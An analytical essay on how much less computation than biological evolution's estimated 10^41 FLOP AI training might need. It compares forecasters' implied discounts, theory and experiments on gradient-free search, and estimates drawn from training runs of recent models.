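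The effect of Hobbhahn's lower weight on the evolution hypothesis can still be compared with that of a discount. Half of the hypothesis's probability lies above 10^41 FLOP, the estimate of evolution's total computation. The hypothesis therefore adds 5 percentage points to the chance that training needs more than that total at Cotra's 10% weight, and 1.5 points at Hobbhahn's 3%. To get the same reduction while keeping the 10% weight, a forecaster would have to lower the hypothesis's median by 4 or 5 orders of magnitude, depending on how skewed Cotra's curve is.

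Cotra had defended this kind of adjustment when Kokotajlo asked how she treated high and low requirements. She replied that evidence against low requirements affects only certain orders of magnitude, so she removed those from within each hypothesis. She saw no similar reason to trim a few orders of magnitude from the top. Instead, evidence against high requirements made her lower the probability of the hypotheses that predicted them, which is partly why the evolution anchor started with only 10%. Hobbhahn took the same step further. His method suits someone who doubts that the hypothesis describes how anyone will build AI, but someone who expects engineers to run a better evolutionary search should lower the estimate of the computation required.

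Karnofsky left the number and the weight unchanged because he used the total as a bound. He noted that, by Cotra's projections, by 2100 somebody will be able to afford as much computation as all animals in history performed. He gave transformative AI a two in three probability of arriving by then, and would be significantly surprised if it had not. He expected developers to succeed by some less laborious route, with better algorithms and decades of commercial experience. A discount would make the computation affordable sooner, but his argument only needs it to be affordable by 2100.

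Karnofsky expressed his caution in the probability instead, saying he could sympathise with anyone who put the chance by 2100 as low as one in three or as high as 90%. He was allowing for obstacles other than computation, such as a lack of suitable training data, which discounting evolution's computation cannot correct for.

### Whether the total is relevant at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, thinks that neither adjusting the estimate of evolution's computation nor making it more carefully can make it useful for forecasting AI. He argued this in a 2021 essay, written partly as a dialogue, that *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes at length. One of its characters estimates in about 2006 that biology performed 10^43 computations and forecasts that AI will need the same amount. Yudkowsky replies that people who invent AI by thinking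 about it will use computation so differently from evolution "that there is no point comparing".

Yudkowsky compared computation with electrical power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but that doesn't mean AGI will run on 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. Brains and computers turn power into thought in different ways, and how much power a computer would need relative to a brain depends on inventions that nobody has made yet. He thinks the same is true of computation. If so, a discount represents the effect of unknown inventions, and we can't learn its size by studying evolution.

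Karnofsky, who wrote the *Reply*, answered that people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, which is enough to make evolution's total relevant. He accepted that someone could reasonably reject 10^43 as a median. He also said he would be interested in power consumption if AI improved steadily as it used more power, reached insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's consumption, and began to succeed at vision and speech as it approached the brain's. He thought AI's progress had followed this pattern with computation.

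In the comments, a reader restated Yudkowsky's argument that evolution and human research follow different paths through the space of possible designs, so anyone who uses one to predict the other has to show that they are connected. The reader agreed that a full simulation of evolution would be an upper bound, but thought that bound was too large and uncertain to help forecast dates. Karnofsky replied that Cotra's evolution anchor, even taken alone, implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. Another commenter thought the two paths were connected, because researchers know about brains and have copied some of their features in neural networks.

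Karnofsky's answer works as a defence of a bound, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a discount of 5 orders of magnitude and one of 15. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against a central estimate. Byrnes's figure illustrates this, since almost all of it depends on an algorithm that nobody had discovered.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay called the discount, meaning the factor between biological and artificial computation, an ordinary uncertain quantity. Researchers could study it by measuring how much computation AI systems use to match people at particular tasks, and how that amount varies by task and by year. The commenter conceded that biological totals become less useful as uncertainty about this factor grows.

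### What replaced the evolutionary total

Cotra came to rely on other evidence. In Habryka's dialogue she said the right question about training was how many more improvements would be needed, each as large as the step from one half-generation of OpenAI's GPT models to the next. In 2020 she had treated language models trained on short tasks, with some further engineering, as one possibility among several. By 2023 they looked to her like the default, which she called the biggest adjustment in her updated forecast. She pointed out that she and Kokotajlo were now picturing agents built from language models, which is very different from simulating evolution, although both ideas assume that more computation will help.

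She didn't convert this view into a discount. Her 2020 hypothesis for training on short tasks had a median of 10^31 FLOP, so complete confidence in it would imply a discount of about 10 OOM. The discount implied by her actual view was probably somewhat smaller, because she thought that models were still too easy to mislead and poor at learning from new information while in use, and that fixing this would take larger models than Kokotajlo expected. She moved towards a larger discount because language models had improved, and this didn't require a new view of natural selection.

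Ahuja and Schmidt noticed the same change in 2023. Cotra's report had been extremely influential, and in one survey it was the second most common source of people's views on AI timelines, after their own reasoning. But they thought it had become less important within two years. Forecasters could now extrapolate from the growth they had seen in AI capabilities, so they had less need for a starting estimate from biology.

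The best-known forecasting models of 2025 and 2026 don't use an evolutionary total. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its timelines forecast relied heavily on time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR records how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The forecasters extended the trend in time horizons to the point where AI could replace the best programmers at an AI company. The group's next model, released at the end of 2025, relates time horizons to effective compute. Epoch AI's GATE model, also from 2025, estimates the economic effects of automation. It relates the share of tasks that AI can do to effective compute, and users can change the amount needed for full automation. A user who accepts the evolution anchor could enter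 a figure based on 10^41, but the model doesn't depend on one.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra's report with introducing time horizons to the discussion. Her horizons were an assumption about training, whereas METR's later ones measure what a finished model can do.

Forecasters disagree about how much the newer models draw on Cotra's work. Kokotajlo regards his models as building on hers, and he recalls getting a median of about 2030 when he entered values he found more plausible in her spreadsheet. A critic told him that his models are obviously not a continuation of her work. Both his models and hers assume that better algorithms act like additional computation. But the newer models no longer derive a compute requirement from biology, which is the step where a discount on evolution's computation would apply.

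A reader can still infer a discount from such a model if it gives the computation used at the point of interest. Suppose it predicts full automation of programming after a training run of 10^28 FLOP, with algorithms a thousand times as efficient as those of 2020. With 2020 algorithms, the same result would require 10^31 FLOP, so the implied discount from the estimate of 10^41 FLOP for evolution is 10 OOM. Comparing 10^28 directly with 10^41 would give 13 OOM, which wrongly includes three OOM of algorithmic progress made after 2020.

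### The figures compared

Davidson's 5 OOM and Kokotajlo's 11.5 OOM are the easiest to compare, because both apply to 2020 algorithms and to AI that can do most human work. The disagreement about long training tasks could account for nearly all of the 6.5 OOM difference between them. Byrnes's figure is larger mainly because he assumes a future discovery. Only Kokotajlo's 6 OOM is for the kind of project Shulman and Bostrom had in mind, one that would run an evolutionary search. It is the budget for a thought experiment, not an estimate of the minimum computation needed.

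In the table, "inferred" marks a discount calculated from a forecaster's compute figure and Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP.

| Name | Year | Figure | What it covers | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 2020 | 15 to 16 OOM, inferred | 10 to 100 lifetime-long runs of a brain-like algorithm | People design the algorithm and adjust only a few settings |
| Kokotajlo, simulated evolution | 2021 | 6 OOM, inferred | A virtual world run on 10^35 FLOP | Simpler physics and a start from chimpanzee-level intelligence |
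| Kokotajlo, own median | 2021 | 11.5 OOM, inferred | AGI with 2020 algorithms, at 3 × 10^29 FLOP | Most training can use short tasks |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | No discount | Evolution's total as an upper bound | A bound doesn't need a best estimate |
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | Rejects any figure | All comparisons with biological computation | Engineers and evolution use computation too differently |
| Hobbhahn | 2022 | No discount; weight of 3%, stated | The evolution hypothesis in Cotra's model | Evolutionary algorithms are inefficient |
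| Davidson, main estimate | 2023 | 5 OOM, inferred | AGI with 2020 algorithms, at 10^36 FLOP | Takes his distribution from Cotra |
| Davidson, alternative | 2023 | 10 OOM, inferred | The same target at 10^31 FLOP | Tests how a lower requirement affects the speed of the transition |
| Cotra, later view | 2023 | Up to about 10 OOM, inferred | Language models trained mainly on short tasks | Progress in language models |
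| AI Futures Project | 2025 | None used | Automation of programming | Extends measured time horizons |
| Epoch AI, GATE | 2025 | None used | Automation across the economy | Users set the effective compute required |

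## Building a discount from measured differences between search methods

A forecaster could estimate each source of savings separately and add up the exponents, rather than guess the whole discount. The estimates could start from mathematical proofs of how much a search loses when it sees only the outcome of each trial, and from experiments in which AI researchers trained neural networks with and without gradients.

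### Searching without a gradient

Mathematicians study a simplified version of natural selection's problem, in which a search method tries values for a set of parameters and receives only the size of the resulting error, without a gradient showing how each parameter affects that error.

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and its error is half the squared distance from the best setting. The gradient gives the direction and distance to that setting, so a single step reaches it. Without the gradient, the search can pick a random direction, compare the error at two points, and move to the lowest point along that line. In a million dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the right one, and on average the step removes only a millionth of the error. Reducing the error to a hundredth takes about 4.6 million steps.

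Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny proved a general version of this result. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, survey Nesterov's work and give the bounds for smooth, bowl-shaped problems:

with gradients: about LR²/ε steps

with error values only: about d × LR²/ε evaluations

Here d is the number of parameters, L measures how sharply the error curves, R is the distance from the starting point to the best setting, and ε is the acceptable error. The penalty is a factor of d. Later researchers proved that, over a wide range of accuracies, no method using only error values can avoid it.

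Searching without gradients is still slower when measurements are noisy. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) studied searches that compare two settings of d parameters under the same random conditions. After k steps, the remaining error is proportional to √(d/k), compared with √(1/k) for a method that uses noisy gradients. These searches therefore need d times as many steps to reach the same error, and the paper proves that no such search can do much better.

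A similar gap exists for bowl-shaped problems with sharp corners. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) reports a proof that a search without randomness needs roughly d² exact error values in the worst case, while a gradient method needs roughly d steps. The AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Pro found the proof, and Kerger verified it with Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

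Natural selection is probably at a further disadvantage because no two animals live through exactly the same conditions. Kerger notes that with single noisy evaluations instead of matched pairs, the error can be proportional to d/√k even on well-behaved problems, so the number of trials needed grows with d² instead of d. An engineer can avoid this by testing two designs in identical copies of a simulated world.

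For a brain with Cotra's 3 × 10^14 parameters, a penalty of a factor of d would be 14.5 OOM. But natural selection varied genomes, not individual connections, and a human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters. If each letter counts as a parameter, the penalty is 9.5 OOM, close to Christiano's suggestion that gradient descent could save as much as 10 OOM. The 9.5 OOM figure assumes that every letter matters and that engineers can calculate a gradient for the task.

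### When few directions matter

The penalty depends on how many directions affect the error, which can be far fewer than the number of parameters. If only 100 of the million parameters in the example affected the error, each random step would remove 1% of the remaining error on average. Reducing the error to 1% of its starting value would then take about 460 steps instead of 4.6 million. The other 999,900 parameters would drift at random without affecting the error.

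*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives another example. Feeding a simple model two copies of every input doubles its parameters without making the problem harder. A search with suitably rescaled steps behaves exactly as before.

In a common, less extreme case, every direction matters a little and a few matter a lot. The effective rank is a rough count of the important ones. It equals the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest curvature. If a model has a billion parameters, with a curvature of 1 in 100 directions and a billionth in the rest, its effective rank is about 101. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) proves that, when the effective rank is low, the slowdown depends on it and not on the number of parameters. It also cites earlier evidence that engineers can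 adapt a trained language model by adjusting fewer than 200 parameters.

Gasnikov and colleagues stress that this explanation remains a hypothesis, because measuring the effective rank of a large language model takes too much computation. They also describe another way for the penalty to shrink. The factor can fall from d to about √d if reaching the best setting from the start takes only a small total change across all the parameters.

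No one has estimated an effective rank for the evolution of nervous systems. If it was 1,000, natural selection needed about 3 orders of magnitude more computation than it would have with gradients, and if it was 10^9, it needed about 9 orders of magnitude more.

### Experiments on games and language models

Most experiments use evolution strategies, a family of methods that make many randomly altered copies of a model, score them, and move the original towards the copies that scored well. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues compared one such method with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. In six simulated control tasks, such as walking and swimming, evolution strategies needed between 0.3 and 8 times as much experience as a standard reinforcement learning method to match its final performance. The networks had more than 4,000 parameters, so in the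 worst case evolution strategies would have needed thousands of times as much experience.

In another comparison, on 51 Atari games, evolution strategies used a billion frames per game and reinforcement learning used 320 million. Both used about the same amount of computation, because evolution strategies don't need to calculate gradients. Evolution strategies did better on 23 games and worse on 28, so there was almost no difference in the computation the two methods needed for similar performance.

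In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) worked with much larger models, language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They adjusted every parameter using only 30 altered copies of the model at each step. The task was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. In most cases they matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many training evaluations. If this result were a fair measure of the value of gradients, the saving from using them would be negative.

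A second group got different results. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolutionary code with a different version of GRPO. GRPO came out ahead in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few percentage points. One model appears in both papers, with these Countdown scores:

| Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
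|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |

GRPO's score nearly quadrupled between the papers, so the size and even the direction of the gap can depend on how well researchers set up the baseline.

Abdi and colleagues also found that the evolutionary method changed the model's parameters about a thousand times as much as GRPO did, and that the model's accuracy on an unrelated test fell by about 10%. Drift in the unimportant directions was harmless in the million-parameter example, but in a language model, a direction that doesn't matter for Countdown may matter for something else. The penalty is therefore probably larger for a search that has to develop many abilities at once, as natural selection did.

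### Training from scratch

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, ran the experiment closest to what a forecaster needs. They trained a small language model from random parameters with EGGROLL, a version of evolution strategies that makes very large populations practical. With 1,048,576 altered copies per step, the model reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text (lower is better). A comparison model trained by gradient descent on the same amount of text per step reached 3.58. The evolutionary run took about 180 times as many processor hours, a gap of 2.3 orders of magnitude.

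The gap in operations, which is what FLOP estimates count, was probably larger. Each altered copy had to read at least one of the 16 passages used at each step. The gradient method had to process each passage only once, at roughly three times the computation of a simple reading. If the two models needed similar computation per reading and ran for the same number of steps, the ratio was at least

1,048,576 ÷ (16 × 3) ≈ 22,000

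or 4.3 OOM. EGGROLL uses processors very efficiently and the evolved model did all its arithmetic with small integers, which probably explains why the processor time rose by much less.

Both figures are rough. The two models had different designs, and the gradient method was a basic one that most developers have replaced with better versions. A stronger comparison model would have widened the gap. But the evolved model finished with a lower error, so a smaller population might have matched the comparison model. A population of two did much worse, although populations that small can work when researchers adapt an already trained model.

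The methods are also still improving. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, used one evaluation per random direction instead of two. Given the same running time, their version did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests and significantly worse in none. A saving measured against EGGROLL, which dates from 2025, may therefore overstate the saving against later methods.

### Why the measured gaps are small

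Most of these experiments compare evolution with methods that estimate gradients from rewards, not with exact gradients. A reinforcement learning program can't differentiate a game to calculate how the final score depends on its parameters, so it varies its actions and estimates the gradient from the resulting rewards. Salimans and colleagues showed that the noise in a simple estimate of this kind grows with the length of the game, while the noise in an evolutionary estimate doesn't. GRPO also estimates its gradient from sampled answers and their scores. Near-equal results in these tests show that two ways of estimating a gradient from rewards can be about equally good, but not how much computation an exact gradient would save.

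The language models in the fine-tuning tests also had a large head start. Developers had already trained them by gradient descent on huge amounts of text, so the evolutionary method only had to adjust abilities that were mostly there. Natural selection had no such starting point. The gap was much larger when Sarkar and colleagues trained a model from scratch, but that was only one experiment with a small model.

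Another reason is that evolution strategies are a poor imitation of natural selection. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, adapted a 7-billion-parameter language model to small Sudoku puzzles using 30 altered copies at a time. For most of the training, every copy was worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. Their analysis splits each update into a useful part, along the gradient, and a random part perpendicular to it:

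random part ÷ useful part ≈ √((d − 1)/N)

where N is the number of copies. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the random part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. The method can still work because it averages information from all the copies, including the bad ones, and takes a step much smaller than the changes it tested.

Animals can't do this, because a population whose offspring were all worse than their parents would decline. Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 copies, which is closer to natural selection, and scaled its changes down to the size of a normal update. The model improved more slowly than with averaging. Gradient descent therefore probably saves more computation over natural selection than it does over evolution strategies.

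### Information gained per generation

Another way to compare searches is by how much information each can accumulate. The physicist David MacKay estimated this for natural selection in his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. In his model, a genome consists of G bits, each either good or bad, and an organism's fitness is the number of good ones. In each generation, the fitter half of the population survives. The genome gains at most about one bit per generation without sexual reproduction, but can gain on the order of √G bits with it.

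The square root comes from the amount of variation in the population. If about half of the G bits are good, the number of good bits varies between individuals with a standard deviation of √G/2. Keeping the better half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G bits. Sex mixes the survivors' genes into new combinations, which restores the variation for the next round. Without sex, new variation comes only from mutations, most of which are harmful.

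A human genome holds about G = 6 × 10^9 bits, so √G is about 80,000. At 80,000 bits per generation, selection could fill the whole genome in roughly 75,000 generations. Assuming an average generation of one year, there have been about 6 × 10^8 generations since the first neurons, which is 8,000 times as many, or 3.9 OOM more.

This gives a rough idea of how much an engineer could reduce the computation needed through stronger and better-directed selection. But the model overstates how well selection works, because it assumes that every bit adds to fitness separately. Real genes interact, and a change that helps one animal can harm another. On the other hand, much of the genome has nothing to do with intelligence, so an engineer wouldn't need to fill that part.

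Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, compared evolution with learning in the brain. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step natural selection takes. He added that if culture passes on even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. Pope was arguing about whether AI abilities will improve suddenly, not estimating a discount, but a forecaster might turn his 1.2 billion into a discount of 9 orders of magnitude.

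Faster updates alone do not justify discounting evolution's computation. A step that is a billion times faster saves no computation if it does only a billionth of the work. Evolution and lifetime learning also share the same computation, because the evolutionary total already includes the learning that animals did during their lives. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 20 years, whether we count that period as one generation or as 1.2 billion updates.

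To convert the processes' speeds into a ratio of computation, a forecaster would need to know how much useful information each one gains per FLOP and how much it has to find. Nobody knows how many useful bits a brain gains per update, and many updates repeat what earlier generations had already learned. Pope's comparison does point to a real source of waste, since most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, while engineers can save a trained model and continue from there. But the comparison doesn't show how much computation this saves.

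### An itemised example

The table applies an illustrative discount to Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP. It includes two savings that Cotra named, cleaner tests of fitness and smaller populations, and a third from changing the search method. The "alone" columns show each saving as if it were the only one. The "added" columns show how much each saving contributes beyond those in the rows above.

| Saving | Alone, low | Alone, high | Added, low | Added, high | Where the values come from |
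|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less noise in the fitness test | 1 OOM | 4 OOM | 1 OOM | 4 OOM | Assumed: between a third and a hundredth of the noise |
| Smaller population | 1 OOM | 6 OOM | 0 | 2 OOM | Assumed: between a tenth and a millionth as many animals, after allowing for extra generations |
| Gradients instead of selection | 0 | 4 OOM | 0 | 2 OOM | High value rounded from the operation count for Sarkar and colleagues; low value and overlap assumed |
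| Total | 2 OOM | 14 OOM | 1 OOM | 8 OOM | |

The high value for noise is close to the 3.9 OOM gap from MacKay's model, but this supports it only weakly, because noise is just one reason real selection falls short of the model. The low value for gradients is zero because engineers may not find a test of intelligence that they can differentiate. They would then have to estimate gradients from scores, and the reinforcement learning experiments suggest that this might save almost no computation.

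### Counting the same saving twice

Adding up the high values in the "alone" columns gives 14 OOM, which is 6 OOM more than the "added" columns give. Most of the difference arises because noise and population size are linked. A test with a tenth of the noise needs only a hundredth as many trials, which saves 2 OOM. A forecaster who enters 2 OOM for the cleaner test and another 2 OOM for the smaller population counts the same saving twice and gets 4 OOM.

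According to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026), researchers had successfully adapted language models with a population of one when the score measured how much probability the model gave to the correct text. They often needed about 30 when the score recorded only whether an answer was right or wrong. The more informative score therefore seemed to save up to 1.5 OOM, all of it through a smaller population. Cho and Han found that part of this apparent saving came from how researchers rescaled the scores. Without the rescaling, a population of two was enough to improve models that were already capable.

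The saving from gradients also overlaps with the saving from smaller populations. The evolutionary run by Sarkar and colleagues needed so much computation because it tested more than a million copies at every step. Replacing that search with gradient descent removes the population, so shrinking it can't save any more. The overlap with natural selection's populations is harder to estimate, because some of those animals would be unnecessary even in an efficient evolutionary search. The table assumes that half of the 4 OOM overlaps.

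### Errors that go together

Overlap changes the size of the total. A forecaster can also misjudge how uncertain the total is by assuming that the errors in the individual savings are unrelated.

Suppose that each "added" range has an 80% chance of containing the true value, and that the uncertainty follows a bell curve. The midpoints are 2.5, 1 and 1 OOM, which add up to 4.5. The distances from the midpoints to the ends of the ranges are 1.5, 1 and 1. If the errors are independent, high values for some savings tend to offset low values for others, and the combined distance is

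√(1.5² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 2.1 OOM

so the 80% range for the discount is 2.4 to 6.6 OOM. If all three savings are high or low together, the distances simply add up to 3.5, and the range is 1 to 8 OOM.

| Assumption about the errors | 80% range | Chance of at least 5 OOM | Chance of at least 10 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.4 to 6.6 OOM | 38% | 1 in 3,000 |
| Moving together | 1 to 8 OOM | 43% | 1 in 45 |

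The assumption matters little near the middle of the distribution, but it changes the chance of a discount of 10 orders of magnitude or more by a factor of about 70.

The errors are probably somewhat correlated. A good test of intelligence would reduce noise, and it might also change smoothly enough for engineers to calculate gradients from it. If nobody can devise such a test, both savings could be near their low values. A problem with few important directions would instead move the errors in opposite directions, because it needs only a small population but gives gradients less of an advantage. The true uncertainty is probably between the two rows, or wider than both if the assumed ranges are too narrow.

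### How large a discount this supports

A discount of 5 OOM is reasonable because it is near the middle of the example's range, but more than half of it comes from assumed values. The best measurement is the 4.3 OOM gap in operations from Sarkar and colleagues, which comes from a single experiment on predicting text with a small model. Some of that gap may come from the population saving.

The three savings together don't reach 10 OOM even at their high values. To justify a 10 OOM discount, a forecaster would need to add another saving or show that natural selection's penalty for lacking gradients was close to the worst case of 9.5 OOM, which is larger than any experiment has shown. Shorter trials are one possible addition, and could save almost 3 OOM for an insect that lives a month.

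A discount of 25 OOM is incompatible with Cotra's total because it would leave 10^16 FLOP for the entire training run, the amount a human brain performs in ten seconds. Shulman and Bostrom applied their examples to larger totals, but even with their simple neuron model, 25 OOM of savings would leave only about eight hours of one brain's computation.

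## Checking a discount against AI systems trained since 2020

A forecaster can also estimate a discount from finished AI systems, without knowing how efficient any search method is. The method is to choose a system with a certain ability, find out how much computation its developers used to train it, and compare this with the evolutionary total:

achieved discount = log10(evolutionary total) − log10(training computation)

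If evolution used 10^41 FLOP and a company used 10^27 to train its system, the achieved discount is 14 OOM. The true discount for that ability may be larger, because another developer might have needed less computation. Grok 4 is a likely example. According to Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

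Failures are harder to interpret than successes. If a model trained on 10^27 FLOP can't do something, the cause may be too little computation, unsuitable training data, or developers who never tried to teach it. The test can therefore establish a minimum discount more reliably than a maximum.

### AlphaStar and the first animals

Cotra used a version of this test in 2020 to argue that training would probably not take more computation than evolution did. She estimated that our ancestors together performed about 3 × 10^24 FLOP every second. Training AlphaStar took 10^23 FLOP, which they would have performed in a thirtieth of a second, or in a hundredth at the higher rate of 10^25 FLOP/s that she used for her evolutionary total. AlphaStar ranked above almost all human StarCraft players. If engineers searched only as efficiently as natural selection, she reasoned, it should have been no more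 capable than the first animals with neurons, probably tiny creatures like jellyfish.

The subtraction gives a discount of 18 OOM, which is more than any of the later forecasters implied. The discount is this large partly because it compares a single skill with all of evolution's 10^41 FLOP, which also produced sight, movement and memory. If evolution produced a thousand abilities as demanding as StarCraft, and each accounts for an equal share of the computation, StarCraft's share is 10^38 FLOP and the discount is 15 OOM. Nobody knows how to count abilities, so the size of this correction is a guess, but the correction should be smaller for systems that can do many things.

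Counting only the evolution that came before an ability appeared makes little difference. Cotra's total grows at a constant rate, so an ability that appeared halfway through the period still took half the computation, a reduction of only 0.3 OOM. An ability would have to have appeared within the first 600,000 years of nervous systems to reduce the total by 3 OOM.

Cotra's framework also implied, based on model size, that the models of 2020 should be substantially less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She thought this roughly matched what they could do. A bee is far more capable than the first animals with neurons, so even this modest assessment supports a large positive discount.

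### The largest training runs

Few developers now publish how much computation they use. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 14.3 OOM below Cotra's total. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, found no reliable estimates for recent models. It quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from the company's overall supply of computing power that Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP, which would be 14 OOM below Cotra's total. The longer trend would predict about the same figure.

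Anyone can check whether such a figure is plausible from the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed that training uses, and the length of the run. For example, a three-month run might involve

200,000 chips × 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 40% × 8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

A factor-of-two error in one of these inputs would change the discount by only 0.3 orders of magnitude. The figure also fits Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which reports that training computation for the top five language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Multiplying GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP by 10,000 gives 10^27 FLOP.

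When developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimated a model's training computation from its benchmark scores. Using those estimates in this test would be circular, because they already assume a relationship between computation and ability, which is what the test measures.

The achieved discount also includes algorithmic progress since 2020. If the computation needed for a given result has halved every six to eight months, as recent estimates for language models suggest, six years of progress reduced it by 2.7 to 3.6 OOM. With 2020 algorithms, the same results would have taken about 10^30 FLOP or more, so the discount would be 10.4 to 11.3 OOM instead of 14. This is the range to compare with Cotra's zero, Davidson's 5 OOM and Kokotajlo's 11.5 OOM, which all apply to 2020 algorithms.

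### Experiments and abandoned models

The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Companies first train many smaller models to compare designs, and abandon some of them. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they pay for a large run.

These experiments belong in the comparison because the evolutionary total includes every animal that died without offspring. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more theoretical reason. It compares gradient descent within a single run to an organism's development, and evolution to the process in which developers copy some models, modify others and abandon the rest. If that analogy is right, evolution corresponds to the whole series of models that led to the final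 run, which itself resembles one lifetime.

Companies run many of their experiments months before they release a model, so researchers have to match those experiments to the right one. When Epoch AI compared research spending with final training runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, it matched each period's spending to the models that came out one quarter later.

A generous allowance is easier to calculate. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the data centre could perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in a year at full speed. Even if a company had used all of that on one model and the experiments behind it, the discount would be 12.3 OOM. With ten such data centres, it would be 11.3 OOM.

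| Computation counted | FLOP | OOM below Cotra's 10^41 | OOM below Shulman and Bostrom's 3 × 10^44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, final run | 10^23 | 18 | 21.5 |
| Grok 4, final run | 5 × 10^26 | 14.3 | 17.8 |
| Mythos Preview, speculative | 10^27 | 14 | 17.5 |
| Largest known data centre for a year | 5 × 10^28 | 12.3 | 15.8 |

The discounts are smaller for the newer systems because engineers have used more computation to get systems that can do much more. This doesn't mean that engineers have become less efficient. For a fixed ability, the achieved discount can only grow over time, because later developers may find ways to reach that ability with less computation.

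### Mathematics, sight and movement

The subtraction gives one number for each model, but a model may be much better than people at some things and worse at others. Mathematics is among the models' strongest areas. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, and says that it had helped solve long-standing open problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean. OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used for GPT-6 Astra. If the model needed no more than the largest data centre could provide in a year, the discount for this level of mathematics is at least 12 OOM.

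Natural selection never favoured animals for proving theorems, so mathematics is a poor measure of how efficiently engineers reproduce evolution's results. Cotra chose object recognition and motor control as her examples because animals were under strong pressure to be good at both.

Natural selection may also have favoured learning new skills quickly, and models have improved greatly at this since 2020. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is close to Cotra's example for testing the genome anchor, a model that learns new video games as quickly as people do.

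The results for sight are mixed. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8%. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models. Since 58% of the questions include an image, models made mistakes at least about twice as often on questions with an image as on those without.

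Even so, the best models did at least as well as people on a single try. The human participants, who saw only one version of each question, answered 90.8% correctly. The comparison favoured people, because the researchers had kept only questions that at least three of four people could answer and that at least one model had failed. The models lack consistency, which animals need because one that misjudged a branch once in 25 jumps would not live long.

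Models do much worse on some narrower visual tasks. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models each tried 2,876 questions three times, and 16% of the questions went unsolved in all 24 attempts. Among counting questions, 62% went unsolved. The researchers later added GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first or tied for first in 14 of 21 visual abilities but came behind another model at perceiving colour.

On other tasks, models see better than people do. *FlowBench* (2026) includes questions about whether objects are within a certain distance of each other. People answered 71.3% of these correctly and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%, although they did not all answer the same questions. A single discount for sight would therefore be a mistake.

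Movement lags further behind, although it is improving quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), a report by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, covers five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now rank first and second, ahead of systems designed for robots, but most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. With progress this fast, a failure in November 2026 is weak evidence of how much computation the ability requires.

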